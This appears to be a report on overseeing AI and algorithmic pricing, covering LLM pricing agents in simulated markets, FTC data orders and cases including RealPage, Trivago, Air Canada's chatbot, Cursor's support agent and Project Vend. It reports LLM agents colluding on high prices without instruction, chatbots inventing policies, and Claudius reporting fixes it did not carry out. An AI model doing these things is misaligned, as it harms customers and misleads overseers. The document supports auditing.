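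The programs were very slow to reach competitive prices. When neither program used its rival's prices, the typical market needed about 600,000 rounds. That would take more than a year if firms changed their prices every minute and over 1,600 years if they changed them daily, so customers would benefit little from prices becoming competitive in the long run.

### Language models with the same task

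Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment in detail and repeats part of it. Two copies of GPT-4 each ran a firm for 300 rounds. Before setting a price, each copy saw up to 100 earlier rounds and its own notes from the previous round. The copies couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

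The researchers tested two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. One also told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, while the other encouraged it to explore and mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the prompt about protecting profitability, and in some runs they exceeded the price that would have maximised joint profit.

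To find out why, the researchers ran an experiment that would be impossible with a human manager. When they returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about starting a price war, and ran the market again from there, the agent charged more.

Garra repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and got weaker results. With the prompt about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the price that maximises joint profit. With the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra then tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a third firm that set prices at random had the largest effect. This matches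 most experience with human firms, which respond better to competition and fines than to warnings.

All these experiments used two copies of the same model. Real competitors may use different software and have different aims. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such differences often weaken collusion. The researchers mostly used agents running on DeepSeek-R1, and told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones over a short period.

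| Competitors | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's prices and one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

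Unequal access to data broke up much of the collusion. This fits the concern about shared information behind the American case against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software. Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The results for three and four agents are also a reason not to assume that one more competitor always helps.

Lee's experiment from October 2026 limits how widely the reassuring part of this finding applies. Each market had four firms, each using the cheapest model from one of four providers, and the experiment ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Mixing models didn't reduce collusion overall, and only the market with one firm on each model was significantly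 less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the other models in them would suggest, because Gemini opened with the highest prices. Gemini also earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets, since they charged slightly less and took its customers, so a regulator who used profits to identify the guilty firm could pick the wrong one.

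The two studies are compatible, because Keppo and colleagues mainly varied the agents' aims and data, while Lee varied who made the model. Firms with the same aims and data may collude even if they buy their models from different suppliers.

In Lee's experiment, the four GPT firms' prices drifted so high that too many customers bought nothing, and the firms captured none of the extra profit available from collusion. The usual collusion score compares profits, so it can be zero or negative, as if the firms were competing, while customers pay more than a monopolist would charge. An overseer should look at prices as well.

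### From a simulation to a deployed system

The results depend heavily on the set-up. In Garra's runs, the same model in the same market ended above the competitive price 76% of the time with one prompt and 29% of the time with the other, so an overseer can't assume that either rate would hold for a shop using the model.

Bichler and colleagues show that the way a company installs the same kind of model can greatly affect prices. In one arrangement, the model received the full history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every round. Two such agents kept prices high even when their products were identical. In another, the model received a summary of its own profits and every 25 rounds produced a set of probabilities, which ordinary software used to draw the prices. Two of those agents moved towards competitive prices. Calling a model less often is cheaper, so a company might choose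 the competitive arrangement just to save money.

An outsider who wants to simulate the retailer's recommender would therefore need to know its prompt, its data, how often it runs and what it stores in memory. They would also need a realistic model of the customers. The simulated customers never drive to another town or stockpile coffee, and no new shop opens when prices are high. Keppo and colleagues observe that there is little public data because companies have only recently begun using language models for pricing, so nobody yet knows how well the simulations predict real markets.

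Simulations can still show high prices arising without any instruction to collude. A regulator who finds nothing suspicious in a company's emails or prompts should therefore still examine its prices. Simulations also suggest what information to request from the company, such as whether its software sees rivals' prices and what happens after a rival cuts its price. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that tests of price levels can miss coordination altogether.

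Auditors can check some predictions against market data. If software has learned to punish price cuts, a cut by one station should lead to a short price war and then a return to the old level. But human competitors also match price cuts, and a price war can end because wholesale costs rose. Testing the deployed software with invented price cuts would help distinguish these explanations, but this requires the company's cooperation or a legal order.

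### What companies hand over under orders

The FTC can order companies to answer questions and supply documents for a market study. In July 2024, it sent such orders to eight companies about "surveillance pricing", its term at the time for prices based on personal data. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* lists four areas the orders covered: the products the companies offered, where the data came from, who the customers were and what they used the products for, and how the products might affect consumers and the prices they pay.

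The companies were intermediaries, which supply pricing tools or advice to other businesses. In January 2025, FTC staff published early summaries (FTC, 2025). According to The Record, the preliminary findings drew on material from six intermediaries: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. The FTC said that intermediaries had access to a wide range of personal data for tools that can influence the price a person sees. The data included location, demographics, shopping habits and mouse movements on a web page.

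No test shopper could have discovered that list. But The Record's opening statement that businesses charge customers more based on such data goes further than the evidence. BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) notes that the staff summaries discuss only hypothetical uses, and Frankfurt Kurnit adds that the FTC heavily redacted them before publication. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) complained that the outgoing majority had rushed out what staff had learned from a couple of months of documents. Ferguson became the FTC's chair soon afterwards and promised a full report, according to BCLP, but Groundwork Collaborative wrote in December 2025 that the Trump administration had shelved the investigation.

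The choice of companies also limited the findings. Documents from a supplier of pricing tools can prove that its software lets a shop charge Anna more because of her shopping history. They don't show whether any shop did so, since the shops, not the supplier, know what they charged.

| Question about a price | Test shoppers | Documents from the pricing tool's supplier | Documents from the company that charges the price |
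|---|---|---|---|
| Did two customers see different prices at the same moment? | Yes, for the products they checked | Only if the supplier keeps the prices | Yes, if the company logged them |
| Did personal data cause the difference? | Only with enough matched accounts | Shows whether the tool could use such data | Yes, if the records include the inputs and rules |
| What was the price before the test began? | No, unless they happened to check earlier | Perhaps | Yes |
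| What would the company have charged without the software? | No | No | Only with a holdout or another good estimate |

Forcing companies to hand over records can also be slow. Six months after the FTC issued its orders, the examples it had published were hypothetical. The Instacart volunteers took their screenshots in September 2025, and the price tests ended in December, within weeks of the report. Consumer Reports mentions a reported FTC probe in the same period, so publicity may not have been the only pressure. The two methods work well in sequence, because a regulator can use screenshots that prove a difference to decide which records to demand.

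On 28 October 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered nine major airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide detailed information for an inquiry into personalised pricing and compensation. These companies deal with customers directly, so they should have the prices that the earlier study lacked. The FTC could ask each company to recalculate a random sample of prices without the customer's personal data, if the company has kept the inputs and software version used for each one.

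## Cases in which hidden influence came to light

A regulator that demands a company's records usually already has some reason to suspect the company. In the cases below, that reason was often a confession, a press investigation, a large loss or an annoyed customer. For each case, an overseer would want to know what the software decided or shaped, who noticed the problem, what evidence they had, and which record would have shown it sooner.

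### Two poster sellers and an ignore list

Trod and GB eye both sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK site. GB eye also supplied Trod, which complained that its own supplier kept undercutting it. In March 2011 the two companies agreed not to undercut each other unless a third seller was cheaper. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes what followed in *Case 50223* (2016).

GB eye first tried to change its prices by hand, but it had too many listings, so it bought repricing software that normally set its price 25p below the cheapest rival. An employee then entered Trod's seller number under a setting called rule 55, which made the software match Trod's price when Trod was cheapest. Trod, which had used repricing software since before the agreement, had already put GB eye on its software's "ignore list" of sellers not to undercut. Both programs followed fixed rules and probably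 wouldn't count as AI, but the influence of the same settings would be just as hard to detect in an AI recommender.

| Trod's price | Cheapest other seller | GB eye's price without rule 55 | GB eye's price with rule 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3.99 | £4.50 | £3.74 | £3.99 |
| £3.99 | £3.75 | £3.50 | £3.50 |

A shopper who saw both companies charging £3.99 had no reason to suspect anything, since competitors often match each other's prices. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have noticed. The case began in July 2015, when GB eye confessed and applied for leniency. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, links the case to the US Justice Department's first prosecution over an online marketplace, announced three months earlier. GB eye received immunity, and the CMA fined Trod £163,371. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons said the authorities discovered the cartel only because GB eye reported it.

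The companies' emails then proved the agreement, and many of the most useful ones were about software faults. In August 2012, Amazon changed its systems so that repricing software could no longer retrieve sellers' identities. Rule 55 stopped recognising Trod, so GB eye's software began to undercut Trod's prices, and GB eye's employee wrote to Trod to explain why. A month later, a senior employee at Trod wrote, "presume your software is broken, so had to remove you from ignore list". He was cutting Trod's prices to punish GB eye for undercutting them, as the pricing programs in simulated markets learned to do.

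There were long periods with few emails. GB eye's employee told the CMA that this may have been because everything was working as planned. If so, an investigator relying on emails alone would have found less evidence for the periods when the agreement was working well.

A history of the software's settings would have revealed the arrangement much sooner, because each company had entered the other's seller number in a list of rivals to compete with less aggressively. Such an entry can be innocent, for example if the number belongs to the company's own second account, but an internal auditor could have asked about it. Even the CMA couldn't get a complete history, because Trod's second software supplier didn't generally keep information about Trod's past use of its repricing tool. The CMA therefore couldn't establish whether Trod had used that tool for the agreement too.

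### RealPage and the meaning of "accepted"

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. Its two main products calculated a rent every night for each type of flat in a building, partly from confidential data about competing landlords' leases. The next morning, a property manager accepted the recommendation, kept the previous day's rent or entered another figure.

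ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, drew attention to the practice in 2022 with an investigation in which legal experts said it could result in cartel-like behaviour. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the suit in January 2025. Much of the department's evidence came from inside the companies. It quotes one landlord who said of the software's use of other subscribers' data, "That's classic price fixing". It also alleges that Greystar, a large landlord, shared its settings for automatically accepting recommendations with a competitor, Willow Bridge.

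The amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), gives figures on how closely landlords followed the recommendations. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it.

| Final rent compared with the recommendation | Share of rents |
|---|---|
| Within 1%, RealPage's definition of acceptance | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | More than 85% |

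RealPage could use the top row to argue that landlords usually decided rents themselves, and the government uses the bottom row to argue that they didn't. Neither figure measures influence well. If yesterday's rent was 2,000 and the software recommends 2,050, a manager who would have kept the rent at 2,000 might compromise on 2,020. That is 1.5% below the recommendation, so it counts as a rejection under RealPage's definition, even though the software raised the rent by 20. Another manager who ignores the recommendation and leaves the rent at 2,000 is only 2.4% below it, so her rent counts as close under the government's wider definition.

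Rents seldom change by more than a few per cent in a day, so even landlords who ignored the software would often set rents within 5% of its recommendations. A better measure would be the share of the recommended change that the manager adopted, which is 40% for the compromise and zero for the manager who did nothing. Calculating this share requires the previous rent as well as the recommended and final rents, and overseers still couldn't tell from it what the manager would have charged without the software. According to the complaint, one RealPage employee said the gap between the recommended and final rents was more useful than a count of acceptances.

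The complaint also describes how the software made its recommendations tedious to override. A manager could accept all the day's recommendations at once, but had to write a business justification for each one she declined. An adviser, usually from RealPage, reviewed her reasons and took disagreements to her boss. RealPage also encouraged landlords to let the software accept its own recommendations, with default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week. If a landlord didn't want this, RealPage trained its advisers to suggest switching the feature on with limits of 0%. The feature would then accept nothing, and the adviser would only have to persuade the landlord to widen the limits later.

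According to the complaint, the software would have influenced prices even if a manager had overridden every recommendation. After she set the rent for a type of flat, the software used that rent to price each individual flat and length of lease. If too many flats were due to become vacant in twelve months, it raised the price of a twelve-month lease, and it could use confidential data on competitors' flats to do so. An acceptance rate doesn't account for these later adjustments.

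These are the government's allegations, and no trial has tested them against RealPage. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Under the settlement, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025). The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms.

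| Subject | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | No confidential data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Overrides | RealPage may not impede them, or require or reward acceptance |
| Limits on price changes | The same for rises and falls, and chosen by the landlord |
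| Checks | A monitor for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months, and government access to the software's code |
| Duration | Seven years, or as few as four if the government agrees |

Most of these terms govern what data the software uses and how it treats managers, which an inspector can check in code and documents. As the Department describes them, they don't require anyone to estimate how much the recommendations change rents, and a landlord could comply fully while still copying every recommendation.

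WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement. In July, the government filed a *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with Willow Bridge. In October, another federal judge gave final approval to renters' settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A legal expert quoted in Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, doubts that this resolves the issue of algorithmic pricing.

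The renters' settlements also don't establish whether the software influenced landlords' decisions. The official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, defines the class as people who rented in a building licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. A tenant whose landlord rejected every recommendation therefore appears to qualify. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court hasn't decided who was right.

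A daily record of the previous rent, the recommendation, the final rent and the manager's reason would have shown much of this sooner. RealPage must have had most of this information, since it calculated acceptance rates and collected the reasons. Tenants had no access to those records. Landlords could see their own managers' decisions but had little reason to object if the software raised their revenue.

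### What Trivago's top offer was worth

The website Trivago compares hotel prices from different booking sites. Its Australian television advertisements presented it as a way to find the cheapest rate for a hotel. For each hotel, its algorithm selected one offer to display most prominently, and booking sites paid Trivago whenever someone clicked on their offer.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Trivago in 2018, and the Federal Court of Australia ruled against the company in January 2020. The court had evidence that no shopper could have collected, including Trivago's own data and the analysis of computer experts called by both sides. It found that the size of a booking site's fee was a very significant factor in how Trivago chose the top offer. In 66.8% of listings, the top offer was more expensive than another available offer. Trivago lost its appeal, and in 2022 the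 court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties.

The 66.8% figure shows that the top offer often wasn't the cheapest, contrary to the main impression the advertisements gave. That alone doesn't show that fees were the reason, because an algorithm that favoured offers people were likely to book could also pass over the cheapest ones. To isolate the effect of the fees, an expert has to rerun the ranking with the fees changed. Suppose one site offers a room for 150 and pays 1 per click, another offers it for 160 and pays 3, and the algorithm puts the 160 offer on top. If the 150 offer takes its place when both sites pay 2, the difference in fees decided the ranking.

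Trivago could have run that test on a sample of searches at any time. It needed a log of every offer considered for each search, with the offer's price, fee and rank. A weekly count of how often the top offer was the cheapest would have been enough to warn whoever approved the advertisements. A shopper could have noticed a cheaper offer lower down the page, but could not have seen what each site had paid.

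### Zillow's forecasts and the people who raised its offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, did minor repairs and tried to resell the homes within months. Each offer therefore depended on a forecast of the resale price, and staff could adjust the models' output.

Zillow noticed the problem because it was losing money. On 18 October 2021, it stopped signing contracts to buy more homes for the rest of the year and blamed a lack of capacity to renovate and sell them. On 2 November, it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down about $304 million in the third quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that house prices had been far harder to forecast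 than the company expected.

Investors who sued Zillow alleged instead that the company, wanting to buy more homes, had added "overlays" to its algorithm's prices so that more owners would accept. If so, some of what looked like forecasting error was a deliberate human decision, and the write-down alone doesn't distinguish the two.

A hypothetical house purchase illustrates what a log would need to contain. A model forecasts that the house will resell for 400,000, subtracts 30,000 for costs and 10,000 for profit, and proposes an offer of 360,000. Staff raise the offer by 10,000 to win the deal, and the house later sells for 385,000.

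| | Staff add nothing | Staff add 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast correct at 385,000 | Profit of 10,000 | No profit or loss |
| Forecast too high at 400,000 | Loss of 5,000 | Loss of 15,000 |

The result is 25,000 worse than the planned profit of 10,000. The forecast accounts for 15,000 of that difference and the staff for 10,000, assuming the owner would have sold at any of these prices. If she would have refused 360,000, the extra 10,000 from staff caused the whole loss of 15,000, because without it Zillow would not have bought the house.

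To do this calculation, Zillow needed to record the model's forecast, the proposed offer, any human addition and the reason for it, and the eventual sale price. Even with a perfect log, Zillow would have discovered forecasting errors late, because it could only check a forecast once the home sold. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. A rule that limited purchases until Zillow had checked enough recent forecasts against sale prices would have reduced the damage.

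The $304 million also doesn't measure the influence of Zillow's AI, because human buyers without a model might have overpaid in the same market. Opendoor, a rival that also priced homes with algorithms, kept buying and lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when American house prices weakened.

### Chatbots that invented a policy

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after they had travelled. It linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

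Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this a remarkable submission, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

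Moffatt was owed damages only if he had relied on the chatbot's answer, so the tribunal had to consider what he would have done without it. He said that he wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price, and the tribunal accepted that he had relied on the chatbot. His plausible statement and a screenshot were enough evidence for a claim involving one customer and a few hundred dollars.

The case did not establish how many other people had received the same wrong answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't show whether it used a language model. With a log of the chatbot's answers, the airline could have searched for every conversation about bereavement fares. An employee could have tested the chatbot even more quickly by asking it about each kind of refund and comparing its answers with the pages it linked to.

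The software company Cursor lost some customers in April 2025 because of a similar error. Its AI code editor was logging users out when they switched between computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI agent answering as "Sam" cited a rule that Cursor did not have, saying that a subscription covered only one device. This was effectively a pricing rule, because someone with a laptop and a desktop would have needed to pay twice.

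The customer posted the reply on Reddit, and other users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised publicly, said the company had refunded the customer and promised to label AI-written support emails. Customers could not see that a machine had written the reply, so they reasonably took it for company policy. If Cursor had required the agent to log the policy text behind each reply, the one about device limits would have stood out before anyone cancelled, because it would have had no such text.

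### A shop with complete logs

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of an AI agent running a business. In Project Vend, which it ran with the AI testing company Andon Labs, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, while people did the physical work. The researchers could read all its messages and see its accounts.

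The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, and the logs showed why. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss after an employee's request for a tungsten cube started a trend. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Claudius offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. At that discount, the shop loses money on anything priced less than a third above cost. For example, a drink that costs 3.00 and is priced at 3.75 sells for only 2.81. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Someone who read only the announcement would have believed the problem was fixed. To see that it wasn't, they would have needed the list of sales with the cost and final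 price of each item.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models, had better tools for checking costs and opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and keep Claudius disciplined. Weeks with a loss became rare. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. A report that counted only discounts would have made Seymour Cash look effective.

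Anthropic suspected that the shop had begun to make money despite the extra agent, Seymour Cash. It couldn't confirm this from the logs because it had changed the models, tools and management in the same period. To find out, it would have needed to run some branches without the agent. The failures show what such an agent can do under pressure, but they may overstate how often one would fail in an ordinary shop, because many of Anthropic's employees enjoyed trying to trick this one.

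### Why these cases can't give a rate

Most of these cases became public because someone lost money, complained, confessed or sued, so they are not a representative sample of AI systems. Suppose 1,000 companies use pricing software, and it overcharges customers by 1% at 50 of them and by 20% at 5. If a small overcharge has a 1% chance of becoming public and a large one has a 60% chance, most of the publicly known cases will probably be large overcharges, even though small ones are ten times as common.

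| | Companies | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge of 20% | 5 | 3 |
| Overcharge of 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| No overcharge | 945 | 0 |

Large overcharges make up 9% of the failures but 86% of the public cases. Someone who knew only the public cases would think that pricing software either works or fails badly, and couldn't tell whether 1,000 companies used it or 10,000. More cases wouldn't help, because they would reach the public in the same way.

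Whether an error comes to light depends on whom it favours as well as on its size. Moffatt complained because the chatbot's mistake cost him money. If it had told him that he qualified for a refund and Air Canada had paid it by mistake, he would have had no reason to go to a tribunal. Errors that favour customers are more likely to go unnoticed within a slightly higher refund bill, unless someone at the company looks for them. Errors of a few pence are also more likely to go unnoticed, because no customer thinks them worth a complaint.

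Court cases are also more likely to reveal influence that leaves written evidence. Trod and GB eye argued by email, and RealPage's staff wrote down how they wanted landlords to behave. If two companies' software learned to keep prices high without any agreement, there might be no similar evidence to find. Many disputes also end in a settlement, as RealPage's did, so the public gets detailed allegations without a ruling on whether they are true.

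Project Vend avoids some of these problems because Anthropic was already planning to publish before it knew how the shop would do. But it covers only one shop, run by the company that makes the model, and Anthropic chose which incidents to describe.

The cases are still good evidence that particular failures can happen. One documented ignore list is enough to show that companies can hide an agreement in a settings page, and a single chatbot inventing a device limit is reason to check a chatbot's answers against company policy. To estimate how common such failures are, researchers would have to choose companies or decisions at random, before anyone knew which ones had gone wrong.
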